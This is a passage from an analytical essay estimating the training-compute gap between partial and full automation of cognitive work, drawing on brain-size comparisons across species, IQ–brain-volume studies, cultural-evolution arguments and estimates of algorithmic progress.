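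Part of that difference may be because the auditory cortex does much more than transcribe speech. Even so, the number of synapses equivalent to one parameter seems to vary greatly between abilities, which is a problem for using brains to measure the gap.

### Why brains give a lower bound at best

Brains from the same lineage share a design, so as they grow they tend to improve at everything together. The reviewer expects that if primate brains kept growing, they would overtake people at nearly all tasks within about a doubling in size. AI has a different design, so its progress across Moravec's landscape involves differences in difficulty between tasks that we can't see by comparing two primates.

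One way to express this is to divide the difficulty of a task for AI, in OOMs, into two parts:

difficulty for AI = difficulty for brains + AI's particular disadvantage

Brain comparisons measure only the first part. Suppose the most demanding work takes 2 OOMs more compute than the least demanding by this measure, and AI's particular disadvantage varies by 3 OOMs across tasks, depending on the available data and how easily a computer can check the result. If AI is especially bad at some of the most demanding tasks and especially good at some of the least demanding, the full range is 5 OOMs. The reviewer therefore treats brain comparisons as a lower bound, possibly a very loose one.

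Even the lower bound could fail if AI were especially good at the tasks that demand the most from brains. Its advantage there would cancel some of the difficulty, and the range for AI could be narrower than the range for brains. Multiplying long numbers is one such task, but the bound would fail only if this pattern held generally across paid work. The reviewer raises a related possibility, that AI might become so strong in some areas that it could work around its weaknesses in others, much as people use tools to outrun cheetahs.

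The minimum gap also depends on the rule used to convert brain size into training compute. If one brain is 10 times as large as another, the minimum is 2 OOMs under the first rule and 1 OOM under the second. Only the 1 OOM minimum holds under both rules, and it is compatible with any gap from 1 OOM to the 5 OOMs that Davidson inferred from benchmarks.

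## What does the comparison of humans with other animals suggest?

A human brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons, and the ancestors of the two species separated only a few million years ago. Yet humans can do all of the economy's cognitive work, such as designing power stations and writing tax law, while chimpanzees could do almost none of it. If such a small difference in brain size separates the two, a small increase in training compute might take AI from automating almost none of this work to automating all of it.

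### The difference in OOMs

*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons, the gorilla's at 33 billion and the chimpanzee's at 28 billion. Synapses are a better guide to FLOP/s, but their ratio is similar. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, humans have a little over three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. In the cortex alone, humans have only about twice as many neurons as other great apes.

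Under the two conversion rules, a threefold difference is about 0.5 OOMs of training compute if experience is equal, and about 1 OOM if experience grows with brain size. Davidson's range is higher, at 1 to 2 OOMs, because he guesses that human brains also have better "software", worth another factor of 3 or so. That makes a human brain equivalent to one about 10 times the size of a chimpanzee's. This guess accounts for half of his estimate, and neuron counts account for the rest.

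He makes the same calculation for rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as ours.

| Smaller brain | Human advantage in size | Same experience (OOMs) | Experience grows with size (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great ape, cortical neurons only | 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chimpanzee, all neurons | 3 times | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee, with Davidson's software allowance | 10 times | 1 | 2 |
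| Rat, synapses | 100 times | 2 | 4 |
| Rat, with Davidson's software allowance | 1,000 times | 3 | 6 |

Davidson estimates the gap between rats and humans at 4 to 6 OOMs. The bottom of his range is higher than the table's because he adds 1.5 OOMs for the length of human childhood. He thinks it "not crazy" that rats could perform 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, but he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. Combining the two comparisons, he reaches a best guess of about 3 OOMs and finds some support for gaps as small as 1 OOM. He gives this evidence a weight of 2 out of 5.

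He treats the two animals differently. He takes the chimpanzee as it is, and a real chimpanzee can do almost no paid cognitive work. The gap between chimpanzee and human is therefore wider than the gap between 20% and 100%, so it sets an upper limit on how much a brain would have to grow to get from 20% to 100%. It isn't an upper limit for AI, whose strengths vary across tasks in ways that an ape's don't. The rat, however, is an imaginary animal that evolution has shaped for office work. A chimpanzee with the same imaginary history might already be far past 20%. A best guess of 3 OOMs lies between the two results, but its meaning is unclear until one decides which sort of animal a weak AI resembles.

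### Is it the number of neurons?

All of this assumes that brain size makes the difference. Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability, since an elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's. The traditional answer was to compare the brain with the body. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body, often calculated as a constant times body weight to the power 0.66. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans a quotient of 7 relative to other mammals and 3 relative to other primates. But the measure wrongly ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas. Scott Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019) makes the same complaint about capuchins and chimpanzees, and adds that a shrew has the highest plain ratio of brain to body.

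Counting neurons works better if we count only those in the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of specialisation in sensing and movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number and fewer than a great ape's.

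| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 86 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 7.5 to 9 (non-human great apes) |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Pilot whale | – | 37 |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 | – |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 | – |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 | – |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 | – |

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so doubling the size of the brain less than doubles the number of neurons. In primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in line with brain size. Birds have to stay light enough to fly, and their neurons are very small and packed even more tightly than primates' are. A grey parrot's brain weighs about 9 grams and has slightly more neurons than an owl monkey's, which weighs 16 grams.

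Herculano-Houzel's research group concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere is as expected for a primate, and not the highest among them. Only its total number of neurons is remarkable. The group's explanation is that other great apes cannot get enough energy to support more neurons, and that our ancestors somehow overcame this limit. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises the resulting suggestion that people may be cleverer than other animals simply because they have more neurons. If that is right, Davidson should drop most of his software allowance, and the distance from chimpanzee to human shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 OOM.

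But some parts of the brain grew more than others. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. If the whole neocortex is three times as large in humans, the prefrontal cortex is about five times as large. Using five instead of three raises the estimate to 0.7 or 1.4 OOMs, depending on the conversion rule. *A Brain for Speech* says it is contentious whether the prefrontal cortex grew disproportionately. It interprets recent evidence as showing that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other areas for higher-order processing, while areas for basic sensing and movement changed less. If so, threefold is still somewhat too low for the parts of the brain that matter most to office work.

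Neuron count alone does not explain why pilot whales, which have about twice as many cortical neurons as people, haven't matched human intellectual achievements. Alexander quotes a review by Dicke and Roth, who found that the best match to intelligence among mammals combines the number of cortical neurons with how densely they are packed and how fast signals travel between them. Whales have a thin cortex with widely spaced neurons and slow connections. This is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens the case for converting brain differences into compute. Slow connections between chips make a training run take longer without changing the number of FLOP it needs, so part of what makes a brain capable has no counterpart in the effective FLOP gap.

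The number of cortical neurons is probably the best single measure, but nobody can say precisely how well it predicts ability, because no single test works for whales, parrots and people. Alexander finds that a ranking by cortical neurons matches our intuitions about animal intelligence very well, though this is more informative for comparing mice with monkeys than for comparing close relatives. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) objects to the ranking itself, arguing that it isn't meaningful to call large-brained primates uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

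### Two parrots and two monkeys

Comparing birds with mammals can help separate the effect of the number of neurons from the effect of their arrangement. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged over 300 million years ago. A mammal's neocortex has six layers with its neurons in columns, whereas the corresponding part of a bird's brain has clusters of neurons and no layers. If a bird and a monkey with equal numbers of neurons are about equally clever, the number probably matters more than the arrangement.

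AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested this in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The researchers chose a monkey and a parrot with a little over 3 billion neurons each (the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw), and a monkey and a parrot with about half as many (the owl monkey and the grey parrot). They collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and, where they could, removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a primate. People then rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed on a ten-point scale. After a pilot with 12 online workers and a panel of six, 104 online workers took the main survey, and the researchers analysed the responses of the 77 who had understood the instructions.

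There is some precedent for judging animals from written descriptions. Among primates, the number of published reports of behaviour such as tool use correlates at about 0.7 with results from laboratory tests.

On tool use, which participants considered the best evidence of intelligence, the two larger-brained animals scored more than 3.5 points higher than the two smaller-brained ones, and the monkey and the macaw scored almost the same. The monkeys did better at finding their way and choosing shelter, the parrots did somewhat better socially, and neither group did better overall. AI Impacts concludes that the data don't suggest that one arrangement is greatly superior, and weakly suggest that equal numbers of neurons bring similar abilities.

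The evidence that more neurons help is weaker than this summary suggests, because all of it comes from tool use. In the other categories, none of the survey's five comparisons between a larger-brained animal and its smaller-brained relative is statistically significant, and the smaller-brained animal scored higher in three of them. The tool-use result depends on a lack of records. The researchers found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild and treated the ability as absent, but grey parrots do use tools in captivity. An animal's behavior in the wild can fall well short of what its brain is capable of, and the chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness.

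Alexander took the study to suggest that AI's abilities might rise roughly in line with the available computing power. Four animals with two sizes of brain are too few to show the shape of any such relationship. In AI Impacts' analysis of laboratory tests on primates, a twofold difference in neurons was about the smallest that reliably produced a difference in measured intelligence. People have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. If a twofold difference is barely detectable among monkeys, it would be surprising if it explained the gap between termite fishing and nuclear engineering. Something besides neurons may account for most of that gap.

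### Culture instead of brainpower

Culture is the obvious candidate. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that many animals pass traditions from one generation to the next, but no other species comes close to the extent and complexity of human culture. They distinguish explanations that start from greater individual intelligence and treat richer culture as its result from explanations that start from culture itself.

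The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a cultural explanation. In his account, know-how accumulated over generations and favored bigger brains that were better at learning from others, which in turn allowed more know-how to accumulate. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had the same brains as the locals but hadn't learned which plants to eat or how to prepare them.

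In the best-known experiment on the question, published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same problems to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well. On social problems, such as copying someone's solution, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third. A child of that age has a much larger brain than a chimpanzee, so if brain size directly improved all kinds of thinking, the children should have done better on the physical problems too.

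There are two objections to this conclusion. The people demonstrating solutions were human, which may have made the social problems easier for children. And if children learn on a slower schedule than apes, a tie at two and a half may hide a big difference in what each could eventually learn. The experiment still shows that the human advantage appears first in learning from others.

In terms of the loss formula from language-model research, culture reduces the penalty for too little data. A chimpanzee learns from its own life and a little from its mother's, and most of what it learns is lost when it dies. A person starts with what earlier generations learned and tested. Human brains have been about the same size for a hundred thousand years, but for nearly all of that time nobody could have done any of an accountant's work. If culture accounts for most of the difference between the species,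 the ratio of their neuron counts is very weak evidence of how much compute full automation needs.

But the capacity for culture might itself depend on scale. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers why other animals never developed it, and gives a 40% chance that the main reason is that advanced cultural skills aren't much use to a species with weaker general and social skills. One mechanism is the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through this many learners on average before someone gets it wrong:

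expected length of chain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts for 10 learners, at 95% for 20 and at 99% for 100. A species that copies only slightly better than its relatives can therefore keep its inventions for far longer, which gives later generations time to improve them. A modest increase in brain size could produce that slight improvement. In that case, a modified version of the chimpanzee argument would still hold, in which greater scale started the process and culture produced the rapid growth in abilities.

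A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Each skill might spread suddenly once copying is good enough for it, while the number of skills a species can keep rises gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point but replied that accurate copying probably matters more when skills build on one another, as they do in human culture.

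Scientists have found stone tools in Africa that are 2.6 million years old, according to Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution*. The article dates our genus to about two million years ago, at least half a million years after toolmaking began. The ancestors who lived before our genus still had modest brains, and rapid change came afterwards. So material culture didn't require a large brain to begin, and it may have caused part of the growth in brain size. This fits Henrich's feedback loop better than it fits a simple story in which brains grew first, but it doesn't settle how large a brain must be to sustain the much faster accumulation that came later.

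### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, published an influential reply to the chimpanzee argument in 2018, which Ngo quotes at length. He argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless for human purposes because evolution never selected them for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Quite simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but would have done little to increase the number of children an individual chimpanzee had, because shared knowledge benefits the group far more than the individual who passes it on. When conditions changed and evolution began to favor those abilities, our ancestors improved at them very quickly.

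Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected AI's usefulness to rise much more steadily than that of apes did. If he is right, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful as a worker than a chimpanzee is.

This widens the gap, because it lowers the compute at which AI reaches 20%. If a brain the size of a chimpanzee's could do 20% of cognitive work had evolution selected it for that, the distance to 100% is 0.5 to 1 OOM, without allowing for software. If a brain a tenth of that size would be enough, the distance is 1.5 to 3 OOMs. Davidson applies the same reasoning to an imaginary rat, whose brain is smaller still.

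People have bred dogs to be useful for thousands of years, and a dog has about 500 million cortical neurons, a thirtieth as many as a human. Working dogs herd sheep, guide blind people and find drugs, but nobody would say they can do anywhere near 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. That makes it harder to believe that an animal with a rat-sized brain could do 20% of them. The evidence is weak, though, because breeders wanted dogs for a few specific jobs, mostly ones that depend on a dog's nose and legs, and didn't select for reading or arithmetic.

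Christiano's critics answer that a limited number of genetic changes, selected for life on the savannah, were also enough to make chemistry and metallurgy possible. They infer that small changes to a design can bring a very large and general increase in ability, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

Ngo doubted the other half of Christiano's argument, that developers will keep finding whatever makes AI more useful. He gave a 30% chance that they will continually pursue all simple but powerful improvements. The field of AI, for example, neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Minsky and Papert. Developers may also train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope for wider ability. They would then be selecting for something other than usefulness, as evolution did. Ngo also gave only a 50% chance that no simple changes could have improved a chimpanzee's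 capacity for culture. He found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that evolution's weakness was what it selected for, not how well it selected, as Ngo had supposed. Shah gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late, for a research problem, and learns it very fast because he already knows so much mathematics. His ability in algebra jumps, but his ability in physics, which he was working on all along, does not. Shah's argument implies that even clumsy developers would see fairly steady progress in usefulness as long as they kept judging their systems by it. His argument seems stronger than Ngo's, since a company that sells AI finds out quickly when customers have no use for it. Ngo himself mentions another reason to expect AI to be useful early. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, whereas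 a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

Most people in this debate want to know whether progress will be sudden, which is a separate question from how large the gap is. If the gap is 4 OOMs and researchers discover a method that makes training 1,000 times as efficient, AI would cross three quarters of the gap at once, but the gap would still be 4 OOMs when measured in 2020 FLOP. An overlooked insight of the kind Ngo describes is therefore a reason to expect AI to cross the gap quickly, but not a reason to think the gap is small.

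### An AI that learns from human text

Language models learn from human writing from the start of training, so even a small one has access to explanations that took people centuries to work out. GPT-3 could write fluently when AI did very little paid work. Our ancestors, by contrast, acquired language after most of the growth in ability that separates mammals from worms. If language and culture are what set people so far above chimpanzees, AI had already taken that step before it reached the 20% mark, so the step cannot also lie between 20% and 100%.

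*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes the related argument that AI has no reserve of wasted learning comparable to the one humans gained through culture. Before culture, nearly everything that animals learned died with them, so a species that found a way to keep it could draw on far more learning, by a factor the essay puts at about a billion. AI developers also waste learning, since they usually train each new model from scratch. But each leading model takes several times as much compute as the one before. If the multiple is 10, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much compute as the newest, so even a perfect method of reusing that work would add little.

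One objection is that a model may need some level of general ability before it can build on human knowledge as a good student does. A weaker model may pick up the surface of what it reads and miss the reasoning. If so, AI would have its own version of the jump, at an unknown scale. The GPT models provide a partial check. By the exchange rate from Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was worth about 2.6 OOMs of effective compute, more than Davidson's highest estimate for the step from chimpanzee to human. AI did not go from doing almost no cognitive work to doing all of it between those two models. A threshold may still lie ahead, but an OOM or two of extra scale doesn't always bring a change of that kind.

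AI might also go through a cultural transition, in which systems build up knowledge from their own work and pass it on. Copying a file is almost perfectly accurate, so by the formula for chains of learners, an AI's discoveries could last indefinitely. Such a transition would depend mostly on how developers train and connect their systems, and it would count as better software in the effective-compute framework.

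The chimpanzee comparison is therefore most useful as evidence that a gap of about 1 OOM is possible. The cultural explanation and Christiano's argument both suggest that the true gap is larger, but neither provides an estimate of how much larger. An AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and one that can do all of it will both have learned from human writing, so two people who grew up with the same language and books would be a closer analogy.

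## What do differences in brain size among people suggest?

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. Comparing people with each other avoids much of the problem that culture creates when comparing humans with chimpanzees. Davidson starts with the IQ difference associated with a slightly larger brain and extends the trend until the difference is large enough to span the compute gap. He took most of this argument from Paul Christiano.

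The designers of IQ tests set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115. Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average. If the correlation between the two is r, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has, on average, an IQ r standard deviations above average. This gives:

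IQ points per 10% of brain size = 15 × r × (10% ÷ standard deviation of brain size)

With a correlation of 0.3, the result is 4.5 points. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses this figure, which Davidson's online summary rounds to 5.

Making a brain 10 times as large takes about 24 successive increases of 10%. If each increase adds 4.5 IQ points, the total gain is about 110 points, and if each adds 5, it is 120. Davidson thought that going from an IQ of 45 to 155, a gain of 110 points, would be enough to cross the whole gap. A brain 10 times as large needs 1 OOM more training compute if experience stays the same, or 2 OOMs if experience grows with brain size. Davidson also tried a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, which halves these requirements to 0.5 and 1 OOM.

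### How strong is the link?

In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 that such averages are too low because many of the studies used poor tests of intelligence. Davidson takes a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 from their work.

Two larger studies used brain scans of volunteers from UK Biobank, a British research project. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2018) studied 13,608 volunteers and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on a short reasoning test, after allowing for factors such as height and social deprivation. Correcting for the test's unreliability raises this to about 0.25. Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) used several tests with about 18,000 volunteers aged 44 to 81 and found a correlation of 0.28. The two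 samples overlap, so the results are only partly independent.

James Lee and colleagues (2019) compared siblings. In their sample of 1,022 people the correlation was 0.33 overall but only 0.18 within families.

| Study | People | Correlation | Standard deviation of brain size | IQ points per 10% of brain size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 8,000 | 0.24 | 10% (assumed) | 3.6 |
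| Gignac and Bates | – | 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% (assumed) | 4.5 to 6 |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.25 | 9.3% | 4.0 |
| Cox and colleagues | about 18,000 | 0.28 | 9.3% (assumed) | 4.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, whole sample | 1,022 | 0.33 | 8% | 6.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, within families | 1,022 | 0.18 | 8% | 3.4 |

Davidson started from Nave and colleagues' figure of 4 points and raised it slightly because of Gignac and Bates. He spent only a few hours on these studies, and he knew of two kinds of error that would bias the result in opposite directions.

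Unreliable tests make the correlation look too weak. If a person's score would change on another day, some of the variation in scores is noise, which brain size can't predict:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Lee and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a reliability of 0.82, but their data suggested the tests were less reliable than that. If the true reliability were 0.6, the correlation within families would be 0.21 instead of 0.18, and a 10% larger brain would be associated with a score about 4 points higher.

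Because of confounding, the correlation between brain size and intelligence overstates the effect of size. Good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both brain size and test scores even if size did nothing for intelligence. This matters for the compute gap because a developer who adds parameters to a network changes only its size. Comparing siblings, who share a home and usually a similar diet, removes nearly half of the correlation in Lee and colleagues' data. The remaining correlation could still overstate the effect, since siblings differ in their illnesses and in genes that may affect brain size and intelligence separately. I would be wary of any estimate of the causal effect above 4 points.

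Another reason for caution is that two groups can differ in brain size without differing in IQ as much as the formula predicts. In the sibling study, men's brains averaged 1,270 cubic centimetres and women's 1,100, a difference of 15%. At 4.5 IQ points for every 10%, men would score almost 7 points higher on average, yet the average scores of men and women are about the same. This may be partly because test designers try to avoid questions that favour one sex.

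### From IQ points back to compute

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose 60 IQ points separate someone able to do 20% of paid cognitive work from someone able to do nearly all of it. Dividing 60 by the number of points that a tenfold larger brain would bring gives the necessary difference in brain size, in OOMs. At 5 points per 10%, it is 0.5 OOMs, or a brain about three times as large. That means 0.5 OOMs of training compute with the same experience and 1 OOM if experience grows with size. Weaker correlations give wider gaps:

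| Correlation | IQ points per 10% | IQ points per tenfold increase | Brain size for 60 points (OOMs) | Training compute for 60 points (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6 | 145 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 109 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 72 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 36 | 1.7 | 1.7 to 3.3 |

If the method is sound, the exact correlation therefore matters little. Replacing Davidson's correlation of 0.3 with 0.2 adds only about half an OOM to the gap. Even a correlation of 0.1, well below what any of these studies found, leaves the gap under his best guess of 4 OOMs.

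However, people who differ by 60 IQ points have brains that differ in size by only about 12% on average, rather than threefold. Sixty points is 4 standard deviations, and with a correlation of 0.3, the average difference in brain size is 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, standard deviations. That is about 0.05 OOMs, eleven times less than the table gives. Using this smaller number would make the gap look tiny.

The smaller number is how much larger high scorers' brains actually are. Most of their advantage comes from other things, such as how their brains work and what they have learned. The table estimates how much extra size would produce the same advantage by itself, which is the relevant quantity when a developer scales up a network without changing its algorithms. In the effective-compute framework, if a person is 60 points ahead with a brain only 12% larger, most of that lead comes from better software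 or data. Scott Alexander's version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten puts the difference in compute between people of low and high ability at less than 1 OOM, and both numbers are below that limit.

Brain size explains little of the variation in IQ. The share it explains is the square of the correlation, so 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 3% for 0.18. This share is small partly because people's brains vary so little in size. If everyone had the same brain volume, size would explain none of the variation, but doubling it might still make a great difference. Because the correlation is so weak, small errors matter, and a modest confounder could account for much of it.

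### Ninety standard deviations

A tenfold larger brain is about 90 standard deviations above average, far outside the data. Nearly all the men in the sibling study would have had brains between about 970 and 1,570 cubic centimetres, a range of 0.2 OOMs, while a brain ten times the average would exceed 12,000. In his summary, Davidson calls the calculation "extrapolating heroically", and elsewhere notes that the way people learn might scale well within 10% of normal brain size but no further. Reversing the calculation reduces this problem only a little, because a threefold difference in brain size is also far outside the range.

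Gaining 60 IQ points will take a larger increase in size than the table shows if each further increase brings fewer points. But networks might gain more from size than people do, because developers can adjust the algorithms and the amount of data to suit a larger model, whereas people with larger brains don't get a different upbringing to suit them. Davidson also found a hint that volume understates the benefit of extra neurons. In the study of 94 Danish brains, an 85% larger volume came with only 61% more neurons. If IQ depends on the number of neurons rather than volume, 10% more neurons adds about 5.8 IQ points instead of 4.5. He left this adjustment out to be conservative.

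Language models allow a rough check. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, GPT-3 and GPT-5 are about 4 OOMs of effective compute apart. If training compute grows with the square of model size, that is equivalent to a model 100 times as large. At 110 IQ points for each tenfold increase in size, GPT-5 should be about 220 points above GPT-3, which is twice the distance from 45 to 155, yet GPT-5 was still not AGI. One explanation is that networks gain less from an OOM of compute than the brain data imply, in which case these estimates of the gap are too small. The other is that GPT-3 was so far below the human range that most of the 220 points were needed to reach it, but that is hard to reconcile with how well GPT-3 wrote.

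### Is IQ a quantity?

Adding up 24 steps also assumes that every IQ point represents the same amount of ability, but IQ scores are based on rank. Designers give a test to a large sample, rank the results and assign scores so that they form a bell curve. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. It doesn't show how much better, so the 15 points between 85 and 100 needn't be the same improvement in ability as the 15 between 130 and 145.

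The problem is worst at the ends of the scale. On a bell curve, only about one person in 8,000 scores below 45, and equally few score above 155, so tests have little data on either group. Adding 120 points to an average person's score gives 220, which is 8 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one person in a quadrillion would score that high, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so a score of 220 has no meaning as a rank.

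Using a range from 70 to 130 avoids the extremes but still assumes that each IQ point takes the same amount of extra compute. If going from 115 to 130 took twice as much extra brain volume as going from 85 to 100, studies within the normal range might not detect this, because the correlation is weak and a straight line would fit the data almost as well as a curve.

One could instead use productivity, which is a true quantity. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the 5 IQ points from a 10% larger brain make a person about 30% more productive, and that doubling the brain would multiply productivity by about 8. Average income worldwide is roughly $10,000 a year, while the most productive people earn over $1 million. At a factor of 8 per doubling, this hundredfold difference corresponds to a little over two doublings of brain size, or 0.7 OOMs. This agrees well with the estimate from IQ,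 but only because both extend the same trend equally far. The calculation also treats pay as a measure of ability, although people's pay depends heavily on the country they live in.

### From ability to work

Even a perfect scale of intelligence would not show who can do which jobs. A tax lawyer and a surgeon may be equally intelligent, but neither could do the other's job well because their training differs. Nobody at any IQ can do "nearly all" cognitive work in the sense that AGI requires. At best, a person with an IQ of 130 could have learned almost any job.

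An AI needs compute to learn from experience. If every occupation needed separate training, an AI that learned all of them would need five times as much experience as one that learned a fifth of them, or 0.7 OOMs more. That is about as large as the whole estimate from IQ. The real figure could be much lower, because occupations share many skills and a model trained on a wide range of text has already learned something about most of them. It could also be higher if the remaining occupations take longer to learn.

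Another reason the lower end of the IQ range is uncertain is that the gap begins when AI can readily perform 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, which is different from being able to hold 20% of jobs. A lawyer's work includes arranging meetings and filing documents, and these tasks count at the lawyer's rate of pay. Someone who could never practise law might still manage them. If so, performing 20% of tasks would require a lower IQ than holding 20% of jobs, and the range would be wider than 60 points.

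AI's abilities also don't resemble those of a person at any single IQ. Davidson points out that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Alexander thought that ranking AI among people might be the wrong approach, because it could already write coherent essays with good spelling and punctuation, which many people can't.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* still uses the comparison because IQ is very general and practice does little to improve it, which makes it a better guide than skill at Go. A person with an IQ of 85 probably couldn't earn a living playing Go but can from other work, and more demanding work loosely tends to require a higher minimum IQ. But like other comparisons between brains, IQ doesn't account for AI's uneven abilities, so the reviewer treats the estimate only as a loose minimum for the gap.

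If both brains have the same experience and a 10% larger brain goes with 4 more IQ points, that minimum is about 0.6 OOMs for a range of 60 points. Davidson calculated about 1 OOM, but his best guess from this evidence was 2 to 3, and he gave the evidence a weight of 3 out of 5. He doesn't derive the increase, which presumably allows for AI's uneven abilities. He also writes in his summary that a gap much above 5 OOMs "feels in tension with" how IQ scales with brain size. If the reviewer is right, there is no such tension, because a minimum of 0.6 or even 2 OOMs is compatible with a gap of 8.

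## Can better methods or more runtime compute replace larger training runs?

AI developers change their training methods every few months, while evolution changes brains over thousands of generations. Developers can also let a finished model work on a problem for longer. Either approach may increase ability without a proportionately larger training run, so crossing a gap of 4 OOMs might take far fewer than 10,000 times as many chips.

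Better methods raise the software multiplier in effective compute. If methods become 6 times as efficient in a year while the largest training run grows fourfold, effective compute grows by a factor of 24, or 1.4 OOMs. The gap stays the same size because it is measured in 2020 FLOP, but hardware has to cover less of it.

### How fast are methods improving?

The usual starting point is an estimate of about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that each year of research has the same effect as enlarging both the model (N parameters) and its training data (D) by a fixed percentage:

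effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

They put these quantities into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and fitted the rates a and b to the results. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the sum of the two rates is the overall rate of improvement in compute efficiency. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so methods became 2.7 times as efficient each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to efficiency improving by a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year.

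Newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell which improved the results. Between 2014 and 2023 the trend adds up to a 22,000-fold gain. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this overlap might cut such totals by a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain only from about 3-fold to 2.4-fold. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

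Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale gives a higher figure, about sixfold a year. In the Llama models, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units of capability. At that rate, extra compute explains only part of the yearly improvement in leading models. Better methods account for the remaining 0.297 units, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

The range around this figure is 1 to 50, and most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama models. The first generation gives a rate of 5 and the second gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last result but had no strong reason to discard it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable models, the estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

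The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance.

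Several things could inflate this figure. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to runtime. And a small model can learn from a larger one's answers, in which case its total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their sixfold estimate for that reason. Even if the catch-up rate is right, it describes how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, whereas closing the gap to full automation requires abilities that no AI has had before.

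According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

### Adding the growth of physical compute

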